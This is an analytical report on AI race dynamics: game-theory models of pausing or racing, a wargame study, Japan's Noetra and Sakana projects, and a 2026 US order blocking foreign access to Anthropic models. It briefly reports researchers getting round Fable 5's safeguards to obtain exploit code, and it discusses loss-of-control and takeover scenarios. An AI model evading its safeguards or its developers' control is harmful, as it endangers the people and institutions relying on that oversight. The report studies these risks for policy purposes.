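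One of the paper's examples shows that even a purely defensive state may race. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which it regards as equally disastrous, so it builds. It would prefer restraint only if it were more than 90% confident that China would hold back, whereas the threshold in the paper's other example is 11%. The paper therefore supports either a very undemanding agreement or a very strict one, depending on how likely governments think an accident is and how much they fear each other.

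Katzke and Futerman could reply that the 10% figure doesn't include the risk that an American project would start a war. If that risk adds another 15 percentage points, restraint is the better choice even with a 20% chance that China goes ahead. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on an estimate of how likely China is to attack.

### What if winning isn't decisive?

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives reasons to doubt that the winner would gain so much. A one-step lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. If each major improvement in AI counts as a level, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military power also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and even very capable AI may take years to build factories and robots.

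A leader would struggle to get 15 levels ahead because its rivals could interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three out of five, where five means being able to stop the best-resourced states. A rival that couldn't steal a model could still sabotage or bomb a data centre. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might get far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its systems. If that happened, no state would have the advantage.

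They use a series of payoffs to show how these doubts affect the choice. Restraint alone is worth 0 throughout.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view they criticise | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Even with the dangers counted, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Only the doubts about winning change that, and they make the two no more than equal, so a state with the slightest doubt that its rival would hold back would do better to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and their case doesn't rest on this table alone. They add that a state's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race, which a game with simultaneous choices can't show, and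 that states can use deterrence and agreements to change the payoffs.

Together, the two papers weaken the case for racing. A race could start a war if the winner's advantage is decisive, and there is much less to win if it isn't. But a government might expect an advantage that is worth a lot but too small to provoke an attack. For that government, the main argument for restraint is the risk of losing control.

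### Pausing or racing at a 15% risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the winner's advantage and the danger vary within one model. Two states each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. Four quantities determine what the states do:

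- Δ (delta) is the leader's lead in capability, and is 0 if the states are equal.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing costs nothing to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Catastrophe is therefore worth −*C* to both states, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *W*.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their model, so it really measures luck. It is the inverse of decisiveness, and a σ of 0.1 is the same as an *m* of 10.

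When both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Take a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with σ at 0.1, the values behind one of their charts, and suppose the lead is 0.2 and *C* is 2. If both states pause, the laggard wins 12% of the time. If only the laggard races, its odds rise about 4.5 times, and it wins 38% of the time. Their formulas give these payoffs, with the leader's first:

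| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to add to the danger. The laggard does better by racing, whether or not the leader pauses, so only the laggard races, and the chance of a catastrophe is 15% of 38%, or just under 6%.

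Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. There are three others: Preemption, in which both race; Trust, in which each will pause only if it expects the other to; and Safe Harmony, in which both pause. With *W* and σ as before, the cost of losing control determines which one results:

| Outcome | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
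| Coordination needed | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Only the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A clear lead removes the need for trust, since the leader will pause on its own once *C* is above 1.4. But it also gives the laggard more reason to cheat on an agreement to pause. If *C* is 3, neither of two equal states would gain by cheating, but a laggard 0.2 behind would cheat.

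The laggard pauses at a lower *C* when rivalry is less extreme. With a lead of 0.2, it pauses once *C* reaches 3.6 if *W* is 1, but at 2.2 if *W* is 0.7. If *W* stays at 1 but σ doubles, it pauses at 1.6. The threshold also depends on the assumed 15% risk from racing. A laggard that thinks the risk is only 5% will race until *C* reaches 5.9, even though its speed boost in the model is also smaller.

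"Moratorium" is a poor name for the careful option in this model. When both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, safely, and the leader gets it 88% of the time. The option is closer to slow development with full precautions than to a ban. A leader asked to give up superintelligence altogether would face a much harder choice than the one in the table.

Roussel and colleagues argue that pausing is becoming more attractive because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI. But his successor revoked that order, and public concern doesn't show how *C* looks to the people who would decide. The Communist Party's warning about an intelligence explosion in November 2026 is better evidence for their claim, because that party governs one of the two states.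 Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Dung worked on both this model and *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not fully independent.

### Adding a third state

Roussel and colleagues leave races with more than two states to future work, though they expect extra competitors to make pausing harder. Their formula for the chance of winning extends easily to three states, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect.

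Two equal states, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, can both pause if *C* is at least 1.59, as long as each trusts the other. A third state of equal strength raises this minimum to 2.45, because each state is now less likely to win by being careful. A third state that is 0.3 behind the others raises it only to 1.65, if it pauses too.

But the distant state is the most tempted to race. By racing alone it could raise its chance of winning from 2% to 10%, and it would do so unless *C* were above 4. Its racing would add only about a 1.5% risk of catastrophe, but the two leaders would then keep pausing only if *C* were at least 2.01. If *C* were 1.8, adding this third state would turn a stable pause between two states into a race among all three.

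This calculation assumes that the third state is equally hostile to both leaders, which wouldn't be true of Japan. An American victory would probably harm Japan far less than a Chinese one. If *W* were only 0.3 for the third state, it would be willing to pause once *C* passed about 0.5, well before either leader would. A Japanese project might therefore be easy to include in a pause led by Washington, while China might see it as a second American team. The model also stops when one state succeeds, so it leaves out any later accident in a losing state.

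### People playing the race

A laggard cannot attack the leader, steal its work or break a promise in any of these models. Players can do all three in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of it between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe it in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

Each game had four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. The aim was to develop AI powerful enough to have effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Every turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their research effort, sometimes in secret, and then a facilitator decided what happened, often with the help of dice. Most games had eight to 12 players. Players included AI company staff, students, academics and people from think tanks, and at least 39 games had some players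 who worked in AI or were training to.

As the facilitators remember the games, companies usually began by racing one another and then joined their own government in an American or a Chinese bloc. Teams stole research in all the games. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI in the same final turn, so there was no single winner. In "quite a few games" the bloc that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, but somebody usually cheated.

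In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most powerful AI whether it wanted to delay, and no team delayed because of safety concerns. Many of these players already knew about the risks and had argued for caution earlier in the game. Some groups agreed to stop before reaching that point, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say those games often ended better. If real decision-makers behave similarly, agreeing on a pause in advance will be much easier than stopping a project that is about to succeed.

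This is weak evidence about what governments would do. The three facilitators designed the game and judged the players' actions, and the study consists of their own recollections. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and give few counts, so nobody can tell how often a laggard attacked. The rules also favoured a race, because teams had victory conditions and the designers made companies run ahead unless governments stepped in. Players who had spent hours on a game may have deployed the AI partly to see what would happen. Most players in the role of Chinese leaders were also American or European.

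The attacks fit Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race could lead to war, but their paper already cites this study as support, so the study isn't separate confirmation. The games are more useful for showing what the mathematical models leave out. For example, a large lead looks much less safe if the laggard can bomb a data centre.

In early versions of the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried adding teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate the companies building it. These teams had few options and rarely changed the outcome. But interruptions to the chip supply, usually caused by a crisis over Taiwan, did slow AI progress in the games, so a team playing a country outside the race that supplies chip factories might have had more influence than these teams did.

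## Which countries can compete, and what Japan is building

A third competitor adds most to the danger of a race when it is close behind the leaders, or when they believe it is. Several governments are now paying for AI models, and Japan has promised up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) for one project. The project's effect on the race depends on what its models are for and how good they are likely to be.

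### What a frontier project needs

A frontier project needs chips, electricity, money and researchers. Developers use many chips at once to train a model on enormous amounts of data, adjusting the model's parameters as they go. They also need chips for experiments, many of which fail, and for answering customers' requests. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

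A newcomer can't easily buy that many chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute. A government that wants its own cluster has to compete with Microsoft and Google for the same chips.

Epoch AI estimates that companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, but most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the top frontier developers. A respectable project can cost far less. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion by spring 2026, and by October it had the best open-weight model. So a few billion dollars can be enough to stay within months of the frontier, at least for a team that already knows how to train large models and can learn from what others have released.

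Such teams are hard to assemble. *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), a set of proposals from Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, acknowledges that the country is comparatively weak in AI research, compute and investment, and has too little in place for training advanced AI researchers. *Has Japan already capitulated in the great global AI race?* (Sugita, 2025) adds that Japan is short of data, because only about 120 million people speak Japanese, compared with 1.5 billion who speak English and 1.4 billion who speak Chinese. The shortage matters less than these figures suggest, because a Japanese developer can train on English text too, and language is less important for a robot that learns from cameras and sensors.

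Clever training can make up for some of the missing hardware. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American model that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers chose their training data carefully. But matching Grok 4 on several benchmarks doesn't make the model equal to it overall, and the leading developers can choose their data carefully too.

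### How the world's compute is divided

Epoch AI tracks where AI chips end up. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, explains that it relies mainly on customs records, since almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is around three-quarters however one counts, as these estimates and one forecast show:

| What is measured | United States | China | Everyone else |
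|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Compute delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Compute in 2031, by power (Europe 2031) | about 69% | 15% | 16% |

The second row comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The forecast comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which gives Europe about 5% of the total. The American share has been rising, and 何 reports that it reached 78% of the compute delivered in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

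Epoch AI found in 2025 that Japan, Germany and France, which have long had some of the world's best scientific supercomputers, played only marginal roles in AI clusters. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* repeats an Epoch AI ranking that puts Japan fifth, after the United States with a share of roughly 75%, China with about 10%, the European Union and Norway. That leaves about 15% for everyone outside the top two. Since the EU and Norway rank above Japan, Japan can't have had much more than 5%, and it probably had a good deal less.

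These figures count chips by where they are, regardless of who uses them, as Norway's high rank illustrates. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are in data centres abroad, including in Japan. These chips add to the host country's total but don't help it build a model.

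The division is even more lopsided for training. Dror Poleg charted the total estimated compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, splitting it equally when a model had developers from several countries. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

### Japan's two AI plans

Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, under the AI law passed that May. Most of the plan was about getting a hesitant country to use AI. The government started with its own staff, giving 180,000 employees access to a set of AI tools called GENAI.

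*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, replaced the first plan less than seven months later. It explains that AI had meanwhile turned from a tool that helps with documents into agents that can plan and carry out whole tasks. It also admits that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries during 2025, in both the number of people using AI and private investment.

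The second plan, adopted on 14 July 2026, focuses on two kinds of AI. "Vertical AI" is built for one field, such as shipbuilding or medical care, and draws on what experienced workers know but have never written down. "Physical AI" controls machines such as robots and self-driving cars. Officials expect public and private investment in these two areas and in semiconductors to reach about ¥102 trillion by fiscal 2040. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) also reports a target of 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by the same year.

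The plan's term for independence is "AI Sovereignty", an idea the ruling party had set out in its white paper in April. The party wanted it to replace "Sovereign AI", by which it seems to have meant building everything at home, and rejected what it called "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism". Under AI Sovereignty, Japan should be able to choose among several models, switch when it has to, and keep essential services running if a foreign supplier withdraws. It should also make things other countries can't do without, so that they have a reason not to cut Japan off.

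Japan's plan is based on the expectation that other countries will have the best general models. Under the plan, Japanese organisations should use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and for now the frontier models are American. According to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), the government has promised to revise the plan every year, so its priorities could change quickly.

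By November the government's language had become more competitive. It is revising its three main national security documents, and on 25 November it showed the ruling party an outline of their economic security sections. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the documents will declare Japan's aim to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China. They will also call for less reliance on other countries' AI and for heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI.

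Aiming for third place makes sense if Japan is competing for exports and bargaining power, since the country in third can still gain a lot of both. In a race to superintelligence, where the prize is supposed to go to the winner, finishing third would be little better than finishing tenth. The aim is also vague, because a country could come third in models, in robots or in how widely people use AI, and each would need a different budget.

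### Noetra

Japan's main attempt to build a model is through a company called Noetra. On 30 June 2026 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) chose a group including the telecoms company SoftBank to receive funding for the project (News On Japan, *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*, 2026). The funding is up to ¥1 trillion over five years, with ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and the rest dependent on progress (Chen, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, 2026). The ministry, then called MITI, also paid for the earlier Fifth Generation project, which cost about ¥54 billion in all.

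Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are the core members, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. According to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), the researchers are mostly engineers on loan from the core companies, from a national research institute and from Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. The schedule has three stages:

- From fiscal 2026, a language model that understands Japanese well, reasons and follows instructions.
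- By fiscal 2028, a model that handles text, images, video and audio together.
- By fiscal 2030, what Noetra calls "Real-world Native AI", which is supposed to understand space and physical objects well enough to run machines.

Noetra will start by using other Japanese companies' computers. It plans to start building its own centre, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, in April 2027 and to open it in June 2028. Nvidia's specifications suggest that a Rubin does the work of roughly four to nine H100s, depending on how precisely it calculates, so the centre would be equivalent to roughly 110,000 to 250,000 H100s. That is more computing power than Huawei's site at Horinger has now, and at most a quarter of what Colossus 2 has.

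The comparison will be worse by the time Noetra's centre opens. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, only three of them Chinese, have the compute of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million in July 2026, to which Noetra's centre would add less than 0.6%. Bogaart and colleagues find that the amount of new AI capacity is doubling every nine months. If this continues, the world will add about six times as much compute in the quarter the centre opens as in the quarter Noetra announced it.

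The budget looks just as small next to an American company's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, and in February 2026 it told investors that it would spend roughly twice as much that year. At the 2025 rate, Alphabet spends as much in about 25 days as Japan has promised Noetra for five years. The comparison is a little unfair, because Alphabet's figure covers everything from search to cloud computing, and Noetra has private investors as well as the subsidy. But even if only a tenth of Alphabet's spending went into developing frontier models, that amount would be more than seven times Noetra's average yearly subsidy.

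The people behind Noetra seem to know this. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026) reports, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, that American and Chinese companies are spending so much on the most advanced models, such as those for cyber defence, that Japan finds it increasingly hard to catch up. Noetra is therefore building a general model for factories, where Japanese companies have decades of experience and data that others can't easily get.

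SoftBank's parent company, SoftBank Group, is betting on an American company, OpenAI, to reach the frontier and on a Japanese one to run the factories. By the end of 2025, it had put about $30 billion into OpenAI, almost five times the most that Japan might pay Noetra.

### Sakana AI's Sawara

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, is trying to build a Japanese model with much less money. David Ha, a former Google researcher, founded it with two others in 2023. For three years the company deliberately avoided training large models from scratch. Ha likes to say that such models lose their value faster than almost any other asset in history, because a better one arrives within months.

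Instead, the company worked with other developers' models. Sakana AI (2026) describes two of the results in a report on its October symposium. Fugu passes parts of a task to several frontier models and combines their work. Namazu takes models that other companies have released and trains them further to suit Japanese users. Ha regards these skills as two of the three pillars of Japan's AI sovereignty, the third being pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model from scratch.

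Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) shows what the cheaper approach can do. The company further trained a small open model from Nvidia, using research that METI had helped to pay for. The result has 30 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. On average over 25 benchmarks, it beat an Nvidia model four times its size. It did best at searching the web and answering questions about long documents. It improved much less on tasks that relied on facts it had already learned, as one would expect, since a model learns most of its facts in pre-training.

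On 26 October 2026 Sakana announced that it would now do its own pre-training, for a family of models provisionally called Sawara. It hopes to release a small version in spring 2027. Ha told CNBC that a larger one would follow later that year and that progress in AI had finally made it practical to train from scratch, according to 凤凰网科技's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Ha has factories, government offices and defence agencies in mind as customers, Faisal (2026) reports in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*.

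Cheaper training helps everyone, including the leaders, so Ha may be right about the cost without Japan catching up. If a model as good as last year's best costs a tenth as much to build, next year's best also costs the leaders less. Sakana raised about $200 million in 2024 and another $200 million in 2025, which is enough to build a useful model but not enough to outspend the leaders.

The plan to use AI to improve AI could matter more for the race than the budget suggests. Sakana presented Sawara as the work of its "RSI Lab", short for recursive self-improvement. Ha wants the company's AI Scientist, a system that carries out research by itself, to refine the models in a loop. Frontier developers in the United States and China are trying to do much the same thing with far more compute.

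### Does Japan need a model of its own?

The main argument for a national model is that a foreign one can stop working for political reasons. Hironobu Tamba, who led SoftBank's AI development and now runs Noetra, gives the example of a factory whose AI-dependent production line would stop if a foreign government suddenly restricted the model. According to SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, the company is responding by building its own model, keeping customers' data in Japanese data centres run by Japanese staff, and operating under Japanese law.

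This worry has become more concrete since a US order in June 2026 strengthened the case for sovereign AI. South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) reports that by July the Japanese government had offered its own AI to India, Malaysia and others because it feared foreign restrictions on software.

Mickey Mikitani, who founded the internet company Rakuten, thinks this is the wrong priority. In a January 2026 essay, which Khabarhub published as *Will Japan Be the World's Next AI Leader?* (2026), he warned against "counterproductive notions of 'digital sovereignty'" and wanted Japanese innovators to work with frontier companies from the United States and elsewhere. He wrote that only half of Japanese companies used generative AI, compared with more than 90% in the United States, China and Germany. On this view, Japan loses more by using good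 foreign AI too little than by depending on it too much. Rakuten works with OpenAI, so Mikitani, like Tamba, has a commercial interest in the policy he supports. Rakuten also develops its own language models for Japanese, so he isn't against domestic models in principle.

Sugita quotes a Japanese technology executive who thinks the country has no chance of winning, because its research spending is a tenth or a hundredth of its rivals'. Sugita concludes that Japan should probably make the most of American AI, and that doing so will leave it even more subordinate to the United States. Relying on American AI will also be expensive. Japan already runs a deficit of about ¥7 trillion in digital trade, and a team at METI has outlined a pessimistic scenario in which the deficit reaches ¥45 trillion by 2035.

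Tamba's factory example is a good argument for having a model that nobody abroad can switch off, but not for spending ¥1 trillion on training one. Once a company has downloaded an open-weight model, it can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government does. Judging by Namazu Small, Japanese engineers can probably adapt such a model for office work quite cheaply. The model might become outdated if its makers stopped releasing new versions, but the factory would keep running.

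Noetra wouldn't make Japan fully independent either. It uses American-designed chips made by TSMC, and the United States could restrict exports of the next generation. Japan could still use the chips and models it already had, but it couldn't easily replace them with better ones.

A better reason for Noetra is that car and robot makers may not want to give their most valuable data to an American company that could later use it to compete with them, and foreign developers may not bother to make a good model for Japanese factories. Whether this justifies ¥1 trillion depends on how well Noetra's models work in factories, and nobody will know that for some years. Mikitani's advice is easier to follow in the meantime, and Noetra doesn't prevent other companies from following it.

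### South Korea, Europe and the Gulf

Other governments have made different choices. Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with the help of ChatGPT, draws on Stanford's AI Index for a short list of countries that expanded state-controlled compute, among them Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Israel and Japan. These four efforts show how much the aims differ:

| Effort | Aim | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
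| South Korea's foundation model programme | General models at least 95% as good as the world's best | About $390 million from the state at the start | Government dropped two of the first five teams in January 2026 |
| EU gigafactories | Shared computing centres for training very large models | About €30 billion for seven | Still planned in November 2026 |
| Mistral, in France | Commercial models, many of them open-weight | €1.7 billion from investors in September 2025 | Trains its own models |
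| Abu Dhabi's AI campus | Up to five gigawatts of data centres, partly for American companies | Mostly private and Emirati state-linked money | First stage, of 200 megawatts, planned for 2026 |

South Korea comes closest to running a race of its own. In August 2025 the government chose five teams and announced that it would test them regularly and eliminate the weakest until two were left. It interpreted independence much more strictly than Japan's ruling party does. In January 2026 it eliminated the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model contained a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Shimabukuro reports that South Korea ranks third in the world for notable models, so it has many capable developers for its size. But aiming for 95% of the performance of leading models means following them, and the target rises with each improvement by OpenAI or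 Anthropic. The last 5% may also be the most valuable if it includes the ability to do AI research.

The European Commission announced its gigafactories in February 2025, with plans for a €20 billion fund to help finance four of them. In November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven, for about €30 billion. That is a little over €4 billion each, less than Huawei's site at Horinger cost. Each gigafactory will rent its chips to many companies and universities, so no single project will have the scale of an American developer.

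Mistral is the best-known European developer, but it wasn't among the eight developers in Interconnects' July ranking. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia chips.

The campus in Abu Dhabi shows that a country can have a lot of frontier hardware and still not be a competitor. The local company G42 is building a one-gigawatt section of it for OpenAI, and models that American companies train or run there remain American. The Emirates gain income, influence and some compute for themselves. They also train their own models, but some of these are based on models developed by others. K2 Think, which researchers in Abu Dhabi released in September 2025, was a further-trained version of an Alibaba model.

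### Do these projects add competitors at the frontier?

At present, these projects rent out computers, adapt models that somebody else has trained, or train new models that are well behind the best. Noetra, Sakana, Mistral and the Korean teams do the last of these, and would count as distant laggards in a race model. The reasoning of Armstrong and colleagues implies that they should have almost no effect on how careful American and Chinese developers are, provided that those developers know how far behind these teams are.

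Other governments probably know what Japan is building, because Noetra has published its schedule, the number of its chips and the date when it will switch them on. They could still misunderstand it. 快科技 ran a report under a headline about the 44 Japanese companies striving to rival China, although the article itself is about competing with large Chinese companies in manufacturing. The headline isn't evidence of what officials in Beijing believe, but Western governments badly misjudged an equally open Japanese project in the 1980s. If the revised security documents describe Japan as the third AI power, some readers will take that as an announcement that Japan has joined the race.

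Being behind the leading projects is less reassuring when it comes to accidents. The frontier models of 2026 could already break into another company's servers. If Noetra is two years behind when its centre opens in 2028, its models could be about as capable as the 2026 ones. By then people may have better defences, and a model for robots may be worse at hacking than its general ability suggests. But Gan's point that every additional project brings some danger of its own applies to laggards too, even if nobody in Washington or Beijing notices them.

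More money could turn a project like Noetra into a competitor, but Noetra would need four to nine times as many chips as planned just to match Colossus 2 as it is today. Japan could afford that, since officials already expect about ¥102 trillion of investment in AI and semiconductors by 2040. Europe could too. In the Europe 2031 forecast, Europe has only about 5% of the world's compute, but that would be 21 gigawatts, more than 20 times what Colossus 2 draws now. The obstacle is that no single European developer would control more than a small part of it.

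Governments would concentrate their resources this way only if they badly wanted a frontier model. The most likely reason would be losing access to American models, because a model built for factories can't replace one that does research, writes software and finds security flaws. Japan's current strategy assumes that it will always be able to buy good enough general models or get them for free. If the United States kept its best models at home and Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, Japan's government would have to choose between falling behind and starting its own frontier project.

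A technical change might have the same effect with less money. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a small company with an unusually good method for self-improvement might catch up quickly, and Sakana is trying to find one. Automated research seems more likely to favour whoever has the most chips, because they can run the most AI researchers at once, but nobody has yet seen enough of it to be sure.

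The first sign of a change in Noetra's direction would probably come from METI. The ministry has yet to decide whether to pay out the remaining ¥613 billion or so, and it will need some way to judge Noetra's progress. Testing how well robots handle parts on an assembly line would keep the project on its current course. Japan would be funding a different kind of project if the ministry started to ask how the models compare with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or whether they can help build their successors.

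## What countries without a frontier project can do

Japan's AI plans assume that it can keep buying good general models from other countries. That assumption failed for almost three weeks in June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its best models. A country in Japan's position can align itself with a superpower, bargain with it, buy from several suppliers or join forces with similar countries. Japan can also try to use its position as a supplier for leverage, because chip factories everywhere depend on its machines and materials.

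### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations that wanted to find flaws in their own software.

The US order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. The law firm Greenberg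 Traurig warned that such an order can also cover indirect use, for example when a company's internal software passes a foreign employee's requests to the model.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could write the same code. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the American order didn't cover. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test.

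On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and it promised to let the government test future models earlier. The foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 were still waiting for approval when the controls ended.

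### How Japan and Canada reacted

Japan had only just obtained access to models of this kind when the order came. On 29 May its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that OpenAI would let some Japanese financial institutions use GPT-5.5-Cyber, in coordination with the US government, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). On 2 June, ten days before the order, she told reporters that the Japanese government and some financial institutions could now use Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. According to the agency's transcript, this access came from a promise by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had told her three weeks earlier that it would take about two weeks, and she praised him for keeping his word.

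On 16 June Katayama said that Japan had not yet received a precise official explanation. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she thought a suspension of Japan's tests was "not necessarily a major issue" and was more worried that three days of worldwide access to the new models had made attacks on banks more likely. If Washington was going to decide who learned what, she wanted Japan to be treated on "a most-favored basis". *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026), a wire story in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reported that Japan was asking the United States for an explanation, which is stronger than the transcript suggests.

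Japan may also have lost less access than the headlines implied. The order named Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available. Those should have included the Preview version that Japan was preparing to test.

Canadians reacted more strongly. The Canadian government had gained access to Mythos earlier in June, and commentators there said that middle powers needed guaranteed access to foreign frontier models. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, calling the order "a massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Gomez stood to gain from concern about relying on them.

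Losing access to one company's newest models for three weeks did little lasting damage. But other governments worried that Washington could cut off access in an afternoon, without warning, and that the order treated a Japanese bank the same way as a Chinese one.

### Allying with one superpower

Most middle powers that worry about AI already have a superpower as an ally, usually the United States. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) calls their strategy the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power backs one superpower and hopes that it will win the race to superintelligence and still respect its allies afterwards.

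The paper describes what states would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI. In its forecast, AI systems take over the main parts of AI research, and a state's power then depends mostly on how good its strongest AI is at improving AI. The leader improves fastest, so its advantage widens quickly until it can defeat anyone. The superpowers race because none can safely let a rival reach that point first.

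The paper expects one of three results:

- One superpower permanently dominates the world.
- The developers lose control of their AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, and starts a major war. This is most likely if progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide how far it has got.

Middle powers have few ways to influence the AI race between superpowers. They are too weak to compete or to make a superpower stop. Those with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but they would struggle to specify which step in AI research would trigger an attack, and they could not carry out a smaller version of the threat first. Countries that supply the chip industry could delay a superpower, but the paper predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains in "a handful of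 years".

The remaining option is the wager, which succeeds only if the ally's patron gets to superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rivals and then leaves its allies alone. If each step had an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones went well, the ally would come through safely only 41% of the time. The 80% is invented for illustration, but the wager can be more likely to fail than succeed even when every step looks likely.

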